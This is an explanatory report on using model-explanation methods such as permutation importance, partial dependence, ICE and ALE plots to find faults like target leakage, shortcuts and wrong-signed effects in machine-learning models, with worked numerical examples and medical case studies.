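# Using model explanations to find faults in machine-learning models: permutation importance, partial dependence and related methods, and where they mislead

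## What can go wrong in a model, and four meanings of relying on a feature

Explanation methods summarise how a trained machine-learning model turns its inputs into predictions. People apply them to models too large to read directly, such as an ensemble of several hundred decision trees or a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers. Some users want to learn about the world that produced the data. Others want to check the model itself, much as a programmer debugs software, but the fault is in a pattern the model learned from its data rather than in a line of code. The model may score very well in tests because of that pattern.

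### Models, errors and explanations

A model here is a function f that takes the values of several features, x1, x2 and so on, and returns a prediction of an answer y. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts whether a patient in critical care will die, from features such as age and existing illnesses. Training adjusts the function on examples with known answers until its predictions come close to those answers. A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the known answer. When the answer is a quantity, the usual loss is the squared error, (y − f(x))². The model's error is the average loss over many examples.

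A flexible model can memorise its training examples, so developers measure its error on held-out data, labelled examples that they kept out of training. This check detects memorising but misses any misleading pattern that runs through the whole data set, because the held-out data contains the pattern too, so using it lowers the measured error.

That blind spot is the main reason to look inside the model. A global explanation describes the model as a whole, while a local one describes a single prediction. In the critical-care example, a global method gives age one score for the entire model, and a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) also separates effects from importance. An effect has a direction as well as a size. For example, predicted risk might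 rise by a certain amount with each decade of age. Importance has only a size, often the amount by which the model's error grows when the feature is disturbed.

Most of the methods in common use come from a few papers. Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. It measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the examples increases the model's error. In the same year, Jerome Friedman published the partial dependence plot, which shows the model's average prediction as one feature varies. Alex Goldstein and colleagues introduced individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves in 2015, which plot the prediction for each example separately. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed in 2017, divides a single prediction among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. Daniel Apley and Jingyu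 Zhu added accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in 2020. These build a curve from how predictions change when the feature changes slightly, using only examples already near each value, so the model doesn't have to make predictions for combinations of features that never occur.

### The faults people look for

Target leakage occurs when a model's features include information about the answer that won't be available when the model is used. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, mention a study that predicted hypertension from features that included drugs for treating it. The diagnostic codes that hospitals use for billing can also leak the answer, because they are finalised only after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, deliberately trained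 three kinds of model on only these codes, from 422,534 admissions, to predict death during the same stay. All three reached an AUROC of about 0.97. (AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so guessing gives 0.5.) Codes for palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status ranked high in importance in the two tree-based models. In the third model, a logistic regression, a code for brain death multiplied the odds of dying by about 113. The researchers also reviewed 92 published studies that used data from the same hospital database project to predict an event within the same admission, and found such codes among the features in 37.

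A shortcut is a model's reliance on a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 preprint on medical imaging, lists several documented cases. In one, the cue for a collapsed lung was the chest drain used to treat it. In another, the identity of the scanner predicted hip fractures perfectly. To demonstrate the problem, researchers at Dartmouth Health built models that predicted from knee X-rays, with surprising accuracy, whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. Knees don't show what a patient eats or drinks, so the images must have contained some other trace that correlated with diet.

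A model for hiring or lending may use a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, directly as a feature or indirectly through a proxy. If the developers delete ethnicity but keep the postcode, and neighbourhoods differ in their ethnic make-up, the model can recover some of the deleted information.

Sometimes a model lowers its estimate of risk for something that should raise it or leave it unchanged. This probably happened in the hospital study, where a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th among all diagnoses as a predictor of death in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the code signals low risk, because clinicians record a scratched eye when the patient has no more serious problem that needs their attention. Their ranking could not confirm this because it used a score that measures the size of an effect but not its direction. An effect curve could show whether the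 model treats the code as a sign of lower risk.

Data-coding errors make up the last group. Suppose a laboratory system enters 0 when nobody measured a patient's blood oxygen. Doctors tend to skip the test for patients who look well, so the model associates an oxygen level of zero, which no living patient has, with good survival. Such an error should appear as a sudden dip or jump in a plot of predicted risk against the measurement. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) includes such plots for intensive-care mortality, with blood oxygenation among the features.

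Nobody could recognise these faults from the function f alone. A model that gives brain death a large weight is correct about brain death, but the date on which the code enters the record disqualifies the feature. An auditor therefore has to compare the model with something outside it, and the comparison depends on what "the model relies on this feature" means.

### Four meanings of "relies on"

"Relying on a feature" has at least four meanings, and a feature can matter in one but not in another. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, distinguish them by defining irrelevance rather than importance. Each meaning has its own null, an exact condition under which the feature does not matter, much as a null hypothesis in statistics specifies what "no effect" would be.

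The functional meaning concerns only the model's formula. A feature is functionally irrelevant if changing its value, with the other features held fixed, never changes the prediction. In symbols, some function g of the remaining features satisfies f(x) = g(x without xj) for every possible input x. The condition can also hold locally, in the neighbourhood of one input, or at a single point, where the slope of f with respect to xj is zero. These weaker versions can mislead. Raskutti and colleagues computed slopes for a network that reads handwritten digits. On the images it classified most confidently, the slopes were almost zero even though the network had used the pixels, because its output was already close to its maximum. Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one, avoided the problem.

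The predictive meaning concerns accuracy. A feature xj is irrelevant in this sense if the lowest error that any model in a chosen family can reach is the same with all the features as it is without xj. The family might be all linear models or all ensembles of trees, and the choice matters. For example, if y = x1² and x2 is a copy of x1², a linear model needs x2 because it cannot square x1, while a flexible model can predict y from x1 alone.

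A simulation by Molnar and colleagues shows that a model can rely on a feature in one of these two senses but not the other. They trained an ensemble of trees on 20 features of pure noise to predict an answer that was also pure noise. With little data, the model fitted chance patterns in the sample. SHAP scores revealed the features that the model used, while permutation importance on held-out data put every feature near zero, since none helped with new examples. Both results were correct, because SHAP describes what the model computes and permutation importance measures what improves its predictions.

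In the statistical meaning, the question is whether the feature carries information about the answer in the data, regardless of the model. The usual measure is mutual information, written I(xj; y), which is how much knowing xj reduces uncertainty about y. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. One can measure it for the feature alone or given all the other features, and either result may be larger. Temperature in Celsius predicts ice-cream sales, but adds nothing for someone who already has it in Fahrenheit. The reverse happens when y is 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. Either toss alone gives no information about y, but the two together determine it.

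In the causal sense, a feature is irrelevant if setting it to a different value in the world would leave the distribution of the answer unchanged. Causal statisticians write this as P(y | do(xj = a)) = P(y | do(xj = b)) for all values a and b, where "do" marks a value that someone imposes rather than observes. A falling barometer carries information about a storm, but moving the needle cannot cause one. Conversely, if a drug's dose determines its concentration in the blood, and the concentration alone determines recovery, then the dose is useless to a model that already includes the concentration, yet a doctor who wants to change the outcome has to change the dose.

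Raskutti and colleagues also prove conditions under which some of these meanings agree. If an experimenter assigns a feature at random, the feature has no information about the answer on its own exactly when it has no causal effect. If the family of models is rich enough and the loss rewards a correct estimate of the whole distribution of the answer, the predictive meaning coincides with information given the other features. For reasonably smooth functions, the functional meaning is guaranteed to agree with them too if the features determine the answer without noise and no feature can be worked out from the others. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since all the meanings still agreed in three of the researchers' simulations where the answer contained noise. Duplicated features, however, can make the meanings disagree. If a model averages two identical features, its prediction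 depends on both, but either one could be removed without making predictions worse.

The table matches the methods to the meanings. Refitting, which appears twice, means retraining the model without a feature and comparing the errors. Conditional importance works like permutation importance but replaces the feature's values with ones that are plausible given the other features.

| Question | The feature is irrelevant if | Suitable methods |
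|---|---|---|
| Functional: does the prediction change when the feature changes? | f gives the same output for every value of the feature | Partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots; Integrated Gradients; SHAP in its common form; permutation importance (with a caveat) |
| Predictive: does accuracy suffer without it? | the best model without it is as accurate as the best model with it | Refitting |
| Statistical: does it carry information on its own? | it is independent of the answer | Correlation (for straight-line relations), mutual information |
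| Statistical: does it carry information given the other features? | it is independent of the answer once the others are known | Conditional importance; refitting, if the models are close to optimal |
| Causal: does changing it in the world change the answer? | every imposed value gives the same distribution of answers | A randomised experiment, or observational data plus causal assumptions |

Permutation importance is hard to classify. It measures a change in the model's error, which suggests the predictive row, where Raskutti and colleagues first list it. But the model stays fixed, so it can't use the other features to make up for the lost one, as a refitted model could. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulations, on ten kinds of artificial data with 18 features each, permutation importance flagged the same variables as Integrated Gradients every time, including redundant copies that a refitted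 model would not need. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) likewise classes it as a measure of "direct" importance, which concerns the model's own mechanism. However, the noise experiment above showed that a feature can alter the predictions without altering the error on new data. The score is therefore best read as how much wrong values of the feature would increase this particular model's error.

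The meaning of SHAP scores also depends on how the method fills in values for the features it leaves out of a calculation. The common version draws these values without regard to the features it keeps, so its scores describe the function the model has learned. Another version draws values that fit the features it keeps, so its scores partly reflect associations in the data.

No method in the table is enough by itself to answer the causal question. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) state in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for computing importance scores, that importance does not imply a causal effect on the answer. This limits the search for faults less than it might seem to, because most suspicions concern one of the other rows. Whether a model will fail when hospitals stop using a certain scanner is largely a functional question, and how much of a suspiciously good result comes from a leaked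 feature is a predictive one. Checking for proxies involves the statistical question, with the protected attribute in place of the answer. Several standard fairness criteria are also equivalent to one of these nulls applied to a protected attribute.

### A feature that helps without being informative

These meanings are easy to confuse, as a small example shows. Suppose we want to predict a lorry's load from its loaded weight, recorded at a weighbridge, and its empty weight, held in a register. Write y for the load and d for the empty weight, both as deviations from their averages and in units that give each a variance of 1. Assume that y and d are independent, so heavier lorries do not tend to carry heavier loads. The features are the loaded weight, x1 = y + d, and the empty weight, x2 = d. The best model is f = x1 − x2, which predicts y exactly.

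Suppose we now shuffle x2, so that each lorry gets the empty weight d′ of some other lorry. The prediction becomes y + d − d′, which misses the load by d − d′. The average of (d − d′)² is the variance of d plus the variance of d′, or 1 + 1 = 2, so the permutation importance of the empty weight is 2. The same calculation gives 4 for the loaded weight. An auditor who reads this ranking sees a model that relies heavily on a feature whose correlation with the load is exactly zero, and may well suspect a shortcut.

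Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor because it has no relation to the answer on its own, but a good model uses it to cancel noise in another feature. Here, the empty weight alone gives no information about the load, but together with the loaded weight it determines the load exactly. Changing the empty weight in the register would change the prediction but not the cargo. If the developers refit a linear model without x2, the best fit is f = x1/2, and the error rises from 0 to 0.5.

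Refitting without the empty weight also makes the predictions depend on it. The original model's output equals y, which is independent of the empty weight, so heavy lorries get no higher predictions than light ones. The refitted model's output is (y + d)/2, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the empty weight.

Haufe and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model has to correct for age, and age scores as important. They raise the same possibility for a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute. The model may be exploiting the attribute or subtracting its influence from another feature, and a non-zero weight alone is not enough to tell which.

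A suppressor is harmless only as long as the noise it cancels remains in the other feature. Suppose the weighbridge gets new software that deducts the empty weight automatically, so that x1 = y. The old model still subtracts d, so it predicts y − d, with an error of 1. The cruder model x1/2 would have an error of 0.25.

How much the explanation methods are to blame is disputed. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas for a range of methods on a two-feature problem much like the weighbridge, and most of them give the suppressor a score above zero. Haufe and colleagues' list of such methods includes permutation importance, partial dependence, SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple model around one prediction) and Integrated Gradients. Both papers treat this as a defect, on the principle that a feature should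 count as important only if it is statistically associated with the answer. The principle suits a scientist looking for risk factors, but it seems too strict as a general rule. In the two-coin example, neither coin is associated with y, so a method that followed the principle would have to score both at zero, although the model uses nothing else. For fault-finding, it is more accurate to say that the score of 2 correctly answers the functional question, and that the auditor was asking a different one.

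The auditor cannot tell from the score alone which situation applies. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, give a counterexample with the same formula, f = x1 − x2, in which x1 and x2 are identical copies of a quantity unrelated to y. The two terms cancel, so the model always predicts zero, and its error is 1. Shuffling one copy raises the error to 3, again a rise of 2, although the feature is useless for predicting y. Trained models do pick up such terms. In a simulation in the same paper, a linear model acquired the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 from two near-identical features unrelated to the answer, and permutation importance flagged both. A third case is a leaked copy of the answer. If x = y and f = x, shuffling x raises the error from 0 to 2.

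| Feature | Error before and after shuffling | Permutation importance | Correlation with y | Rise in error after refitting without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressor (empty weight) | 0, then 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One of two useless copies that cancel | 1, then 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaked copy of the answer | 0, then 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns separate the three cases here, though neither is reliable alone. A feature that works only in combination, like one of the coins, also has a correlation of zero. A leaked feature with a near-duplicate elsewhere in the data would show almost no rise after refitting, because the model would use the duplicate instead. No column distinguishes a leaked answer from a legitimate feature that predicts very well. To tell them apart, Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the moment of prediction in advance, then checking with clinicians and the records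 of when data entered the system whether anyone would have known each variable's value by then.

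## Shuffling a feature to measure how much accuracy depends on it

Permutation importance is often the first check on a new model because it works with any trained model and needs only some examples with known answers.

### The calculation

scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, part of the user guide to a popular Python library, sets out the algorithm in roughly these steps:

1. Compute the model's error on a set of examples, and call it e.
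2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the examples. Leave the other features and the answers alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table, without retraining it, and compute the new error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles, K times in all, which gives the errors e1 to eK.
5. Average these errors and subtract e. Then put the column back in order and move on to the next feature.

In symbols, the importance of feature j is (e1 + … + eK)/K − e. Some people divide by e instead of subtracting it, so a result of 1, not 0, means that shuffling made no difference. The ratio has no units, which makes it useful for comparing models that predict different quantities. However, it can become very large when e is close to zero, as may happen in a model with a bad leak, and it is undefined for a perfect model like the one for the lorries. For a measure such as accuracy, where higher is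 better, the importance is the original score minus the average score after shuffling.

Suppose a model predicts a hospital stay as one day, plus two days for each existing illness, plus one day if the patient came in as an emergency. The table shows six patients before and after one shuffle of the illness column.

| Patient | Illnesses | Emergency | Actual stay | Predicted stay | Squared error | Illnesses after shuffling | New prediction | New squared error |
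|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| D | 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 9 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

This shuffle raises the average squared error from 1 to 5, so it gives the illness count an importance of 4 when measured as a difference, or 5 as a ratio.

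The emergency column shows why one shuffle isn't enough. If the shuffle swaps only the values of patients A and B, the error rises to 2 and the importance is 1. If it swaps only those of E and F, the error falls to 0.67 and the importance is −0.33, as if the model would do better without correct values. Over all 720 possible shuffles, the average importance is 6.67 for the illness count and 0.83 for the emergency column. A column that the model ignores, such as the bed number, would score zero on every shuffle.

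### Choosing the settings

The first choice is whether to shuffle the feature in the training data or in held-out data. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* compares the two on a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The developers added two columns of random values, one with a different number for every passenger and one with only three categories. Their random forest classified every training passenger correctly but only 81.4% of the held-out ones, so it had memorised a good deal of the training data. Both random columns scored close to zero on held-out data but noticeably higher on the training data, because the forest had used them to memorise passengers. The developers then required every final group in a tree to contain at least 20 passengers, which makes memorising harder. Training accuracy dropped to 81.0%, held-out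 accuracy rose to 83.2%, and the random columns lost importance.

Held-out data is the better default for finding leaks and shortcuts, since both raise accuracy on held-out data too. Training data is also useful when someone suspects overfitting or has no data to spare. The documentation of ELI5, another Python library, notes that using training data still allows inspection of the model. Random forests can provide held-out data even when there is none to spare. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) explains that each tree trains on a random sample containing about two-thirds of the examples, so the remaining third can serve as held-out data for that tree.

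The choice of accuracy measure can change which features seem to matter. An example in the scikit-learn user guide tests a linear model of diabetes data and keeps only the features whose average importance is more than two standard deviations above zero. Four features pass when the measure is R², the share of the variation in the target that the model accounts for. Sex, the weakest of the four, does not pass when the measure is the average percentage error.

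The choice of performance measure matters most when one outcome is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients die, and the model uses a single feature to raise an alarm for 10 of those 20 and for nobody else. Shuffling the feature reassigns the ten alarms at random, so nearly all of them go to survivors. Accuracy falls only from 99% to about 97%, while the share of deaths the model catches falls from 50% to about 1%. An auditor who looked only at accuracy could easily overlook the feature, even though every alarm depends on it.

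Repeating the shuffle takes only computing time. The scikit-learn function shuffles each feature five times by default, according to its source code in the Debian archive, though the library's own examples use 10 or 30 repeats. Small data sets need more repeats, as the example of the six patients shows. Molnar and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across shuffles, or across random resamples of the examples, as an interval around the score. This interval describes one fixed model, so it doesn't measure whether a retrained model would rank the features the same way.

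You can also shuffle several columns together, moving each example's values as a block. This helps when there are too many columns to examine one by one. Molnar and colleagues mention a study that predicted personality from 1,821 features of smartphone use, which researchers grouped into categories such as music listening and app usage. Grouping also helps find leaks, because all the columns from one billing system may share the same fault, and correlated columns can each score low when shuffled individually.

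The scores of single features do not add up to the group's score. In the two-coin example, where the answer depends on whether the coins differ, shuffling either coin makes the model wrong half the time, and so does shuffling both as a pair. Each coin scores 0.5 and so does the pair, because each coin's score includes the whole of the interaction between them.

### The importance score built into tree models

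Many published rankings instead use split-based importance, a calculation built into tree libraries. A decision tree repeatedly splits the training examples in two, for instance into passengers above and below a certain age, and picks the split that makes the outcomes on each side as uniform as possible. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. If five of ten passengers survived, the impurity is 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. Suppose splitting them by sex gives five women, four of whom survived, and five men, one of whom survived. Each side has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the split reduces the impurity by 0.18. Split-based importance adds up these reductions for each feature across all the trees, weighting each reduction by the number of examples being split.

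The score is quick to compute because training already produces the numbers it needs, but it has two weaknesses. It uses only training data, so a feature gets credit even for splits that fit the training examples but don't help predict new ones. It also favours features with many distinct values. A column with 1,000 different numbers offers 999 places to split, while a yes-or-no column offers only one. With so many places to split, one will often separate the outcomes by luck, especially deep in a tree where few examples remain. In the scikit-learn example, the random number ranked among the most important features for predicting who survived the Titanic, well above the random column with three categories.

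Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018), in *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, found the same problem in random forests trained on New York rental listings. In the forest that predicted how much interest a listing would attract, the default score ranked a column of random numbers above the number of bedrooms, while permutation importance ranked the random column last. In the forest that predicted rent, the default score ranked the number of bathrooms first, but permutation importance ranked it last among the real features.

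The bias makes fault-finding harder because the columns an auditor most wants to check, such as record numbers, timestamps and file names, often have a different value in every row. These columns can rank high in a split-based list even when they do no harm on new data. The list is easier to trust when all the features have the same number of values. Ramadan and colleagues used the default scores of their two tree libraries, both split-based, and a do-not-resuscitate code ranked first in one model and second in the other. The bias toward features with many distinct values can't explain that result, because each code is either present or absent.

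### Reading the scores for signs of a fault

A feature that scores far above the rest is worth investigating, particularly if the model is more accurate than should be possible for the problem. The hypertension model mentioned earlier is an example. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, built it from state-wide health records, and it reached an AUROC of 0.87 on patients from a later period. About half of those in its highest risk group received a diagnosis within a year, compared with just over 1% in the lowest.

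Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, then examined the importance ranking in the study's appendix. Five of the top six features were common drugs for high blood pressure. The study's discussion of important predictors had focused on demographic features, chronic diseases and mental illness, none of which ranked near the top. They suspected that the model was identifying people who already had hypertension but whose records did not yet say so, which a doctor could infer from the prescriptions without a model. They asked for the AUROC without the drugs, which would show how much of the performance depended on them.

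They ran that kind of comparison themselves when predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Their features included mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after admission to the unit. Without it, the AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the share of predicted admissions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%.

A positive score for a column that should be meaningless, such as a row number or file name, is also a warning. If the score is positive only on training data, the model has probably used the column to memorise examples. If it stays clearly positive on held-out data, the column must carry some information about the answer, usually because of how the data was assembled. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues give the example of patient numbers in a study that covers several hospitals. Patients from one hospital tend to have similar numbers, so a model that predicts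 cancer can learn which range belongs to the oncology hospital. Adding a column of random numbers before training, as Parr and colleagues did, shows how large a score can get by chance.

Both warnings appeared in a competition to predict which of a university's research grant applications would succeed. *Tabular Modeling Deep Dive*, a chapter from a course book by Jeremy Howard and Sylvain Gugger, reports that Howard's random forest predicted over 95% of cases correctly. Its most important features were identifier columns with no apparent meaning, followed by dates. Nearly all applications dated on a Sunday had succeeded, and many successful ones were dated 1 January.

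Identifiers have so many values that a high rank alone would have been weak evidence, so Howard plotted the predictions against each identifier. He found that a blank almost always went with rejection. The university filled in much of this information only after it accepted an application. The dates also came from processing successful applications, which was often completed automatically in a batch at the end of the week or year, and the data recorded that date. None of this information would have been available for a new application.

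Sometimes a fault shows up as an importance score that is too low. The Mindful Modeler newsletter post *Use interpretability to improve and debug your ML model* describes a model that forecast water flow at 26 sites in the western United States. The model issued forecasts on several dates between January and July. The later forecasts should have been better because more was known by then, but the error jumped on the last date. The newsletter's author shuffled the features among the forecasts for that date only, and every weather feature scored zero, which helped him find the mistake. He had accidentally filled the weather columns with missing values for that date, so shuffling them changed nothing, and the software had accepted them without an error message.

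A high importance score is not enough to show that a feature leaks the outcome, though. Sex was rightly one of the most important features in the Titanic model, because women were much more likely to survive. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can identify leakage, and that researchers need an account of how each feature relates to the outcome over time. The same laboratory value can be acceptable in one study and a leak in another. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of AI studies, found many models whose inputs included laboratory values that help to define the disease. The review accepts these models for automating classification, but not as evidence that the disease can be predicted early.

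### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found leakage in their own fields, and by 2023 had counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts don't show how common leakage is overall, because nobody has checked a random sample of all published work. The proportions vary widely between reviews. In law, 156 of 171 papers had problems, while in one review of brain imaging, 18 of 122 did.

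Importance scores could expose only some of these errors. Kapoor and Narayanan use "leakage" more broadly than this report has so far, to cover anything that makes a test overstate a model's performance, including a missing test set or the same patient in both the training and the test data. Only seven of the 41 entries on the list mention illegitimate features, the kind of leak that has its own column. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes a leak without one. Researchers split a set of brain scans into training and test data slice by slice, so that slices from one person could end up in both sets, and measured an accuracy of 94%. When they kept each person's slices together, accuracy was 66%. Shuffling the columns one by one would not have revealed the error, because no column caused it.

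Later reviews disagree about how widespread the problem is. Leaky billing codes appeared in 40% of the studies that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed. Of the 40 studies covered by *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, more than 60% selected features or filled in missing values before setting the test data aside, which lets information from the test data into training. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 studies at low risk of leakage, but its reviewers relied on the studies' own descriptions of their methods. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four papers on predicting civil wars by going through the code and data, and concluded that nobody could have caught any of the errors by reading the papers. The neuroimaging result is therefore weak evidence that leakage is rare in that field.

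### What the score leaves out

A model can depend on a feature that gets a low score, and a bad model can even depend entirely on one that scores zero. The scikit-learn guide warns that a feature with little importance in a bad model could be very important in a good one, and advises checking accuracy on held-out data before computing any scores.

If a model has one feature, f = cx, and is scored by squared error, shuffling x keeps the spread of the predictions the same but destroys their connection with the answer, y. The importance of x is then 2c × Cov(x, y), where the covariance, Cov(x, y), measures how far x and y rise and fall together. If x is unrelated to y in the data, the importance is zero however large c is. For example, if c = 1 and x and y are independent, each with variance 1, the error is 2 both before and after shuffling, while a model that ignored x and always predicted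 the average of y would have an error of 1. The noise features in Molnar and colleagues' simulation scored near zero for the same reason, although the model used them.

The formula implies that permutation importance can miss a shortcut. Suppose a model relies on the scanner's identity, which predicted fractures at the hospital that supplied the training data. At a new hospital where the scanner is unrelated to fractures, its importance will be about zero even though it makes the predictions worse. If the relation is reversed there, the score will be negative, because shuffled values cause less error than the real ones. The auditor should therefore compute the score on data where the suspected cue still predicts the outcome, or measure how much shuffling changes the predictions, without comparing them to the answers. In the example with c = 1, the average squared change is 2, which reveals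 the dependence.

Even for an accurate model, the score is an average, so it can hide which predictions depend most on the feature. In the hospital table, patient F, who had the most illnesses and the longest stay, accounts for nearly half of the average rise in error from shuffling the illness count. Shuffling within one group of examples, as the newsletter's author did for one forecast date, is a simple way to measure how much the model relies on the feature for that group.

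Permutation importance also cannot score anything that is not one of the model's features. If the developers have removed ethnicity, for instance, but postcode acts as a proxy for it, the ranking will list postcode without showing its link to ethnicity.

Permutation importance also doesn't show the direction of an effect. The illness count could have a large importance because the model adds two days to the predicted stay for each illness. It could also have one because the model subtracts two days, if sicker patients in the data really did leave the hospital sooner (perhaps because it transferred them elsewhere). To tell which, an auditor has to look at how the predictions change with the number of illnesses.

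## Plotting how predictions change as a feature changes

An auditor can see the direction of a feature's effect by changing the feature and plotting the model's predictions. Partial dependence plots, ICE curves and ALE plots all do this, but they differ in which examples they change, how far they change them and how much they average.

### Partial dependence and its individual curves

To draw a partial dependence plot:

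1. Choose a grid of values for the feature, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3 existing illnesses.
2. Set the feature to the first of these values for every example. Leave the other features alone.
3. Run the model on the altered table and average its predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining value, then join the averages with a line.

In symbols, PD(v) = [f(v, c1) + … + f(v, cn)]/n, where v is the grid value and ci stands for the other features of example i. The formula doesn't use the known answers, so the plot needs no labelled data and can't show how accurate the model is.

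The hospital model from the previous section predicts a stay of one day, plus two days per illness, plus one day for an emergency. Three of the six patients were emergencies. If we set every patient's number of illnesses to zero, the model predicts two days for those three and one day for the others, an average of 1.5. The averages for one, two and three illnesses are 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5. Plotting these averages against the number of illnesses gives a line that rises by two days per illness, so the model predicts longer stays for patients with more illnesses.

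ICE curves use the same calculation without the averaging, so each patient gets a separate line. Here the lines run through 1, 3, 5 and 7 for ordinary admissions and through 2, 4, 6 and 8 for emergencies. The preprint that introduced these curves, *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013), marks each line at the example's actual value. Every other point on the line is a prediction for a hypothetical patient.

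The lines in this example are parallel because the model is additive, meaning that f = g(x) + h(c), where x is the plotted feature and c is the other features. The partial dependence at x = v is then g(v) plus the average of h, which is the same for every v. The plot is therefore g shifted vertically by a constant.

Averaging the predictions only for patients who really have each number of illnesses mixes in the effects of other features. In the hospital data, those averages are 2, 3.5, 5.5 and 7 days. The first increase is 1.5 days instead of 2 because the only patient with no illnesses came in as an emergency.

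### How an ALE plot differs

An ALE plot also uses only the examples near each value, but it avoids this mixing by comparing each example with itself. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, an early version of the ALE paper, gives a procedure that amounts to this:

1. Divide the feature's range into bins that hold roughly equal numbers of examples.
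2. For each example in a bin, predict once with the feature at the bin's lower edge and once with it at the upper edge. Subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences within each bin.
4. Add up the averages from left to right to get the curve.
5. Shift the curve up or down so that its average over the examples is zero.

Before the final shift, the curve's height at the upper edge of bin k is D1 + D2 + … + Dk, where Dk is the average difference in bin k.

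We can divide the hospital data into bins of 0 to 1 illness (patients A, B and C), 1 to 2 (D and E) and 2 to 3 (F). At the edges of the first bin, the predictions are 2 and 4 for patient C, an emergency, and 1 and 3 for patient B. Both differences are 2, because the extra day for an emergency cancels in the subtraction. The curve passes through 0, 2, 4 and 6 before centring, and through −3, −1, 1 and 3 afterwards. This is the partial dependence line shifted down by 4.5. Like partial dependence, ALE recovers the exact curve for any additive model.

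ALE is preferable mainly because partial dependence can become unreliable when features are correlated. ALE also needs less computation, because it makes only two predictions per example however many bins there are. A partial dependence plot with 50 grid points needs 25 times as many, by Apley's count. But a bin with few examples can produce a step with a large error, and the accumulation carries that error into the rest of the curve. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) builds importance scores from ALE curves.

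### The pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of an effect with the wrong sign. In the mid-1990s, a large American project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

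Another model in the project was a set of readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other people with pneumonia. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk.

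The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had spotted. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the weight responsible and change it.

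Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, with 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died. They trained an interpretable additive model, whose prediction is a sum of one curve per feature and ten terms for pairs of features. Because the curves were part of the model itself, they could read them directly, without a separate explanation method. The model was slightly more accurate than a random forest, with an AUROC of 0.858 against 0.846.

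The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier and get more of it. An expert can easily repair an additive model by deleting or redrawing one curve without changing the others.

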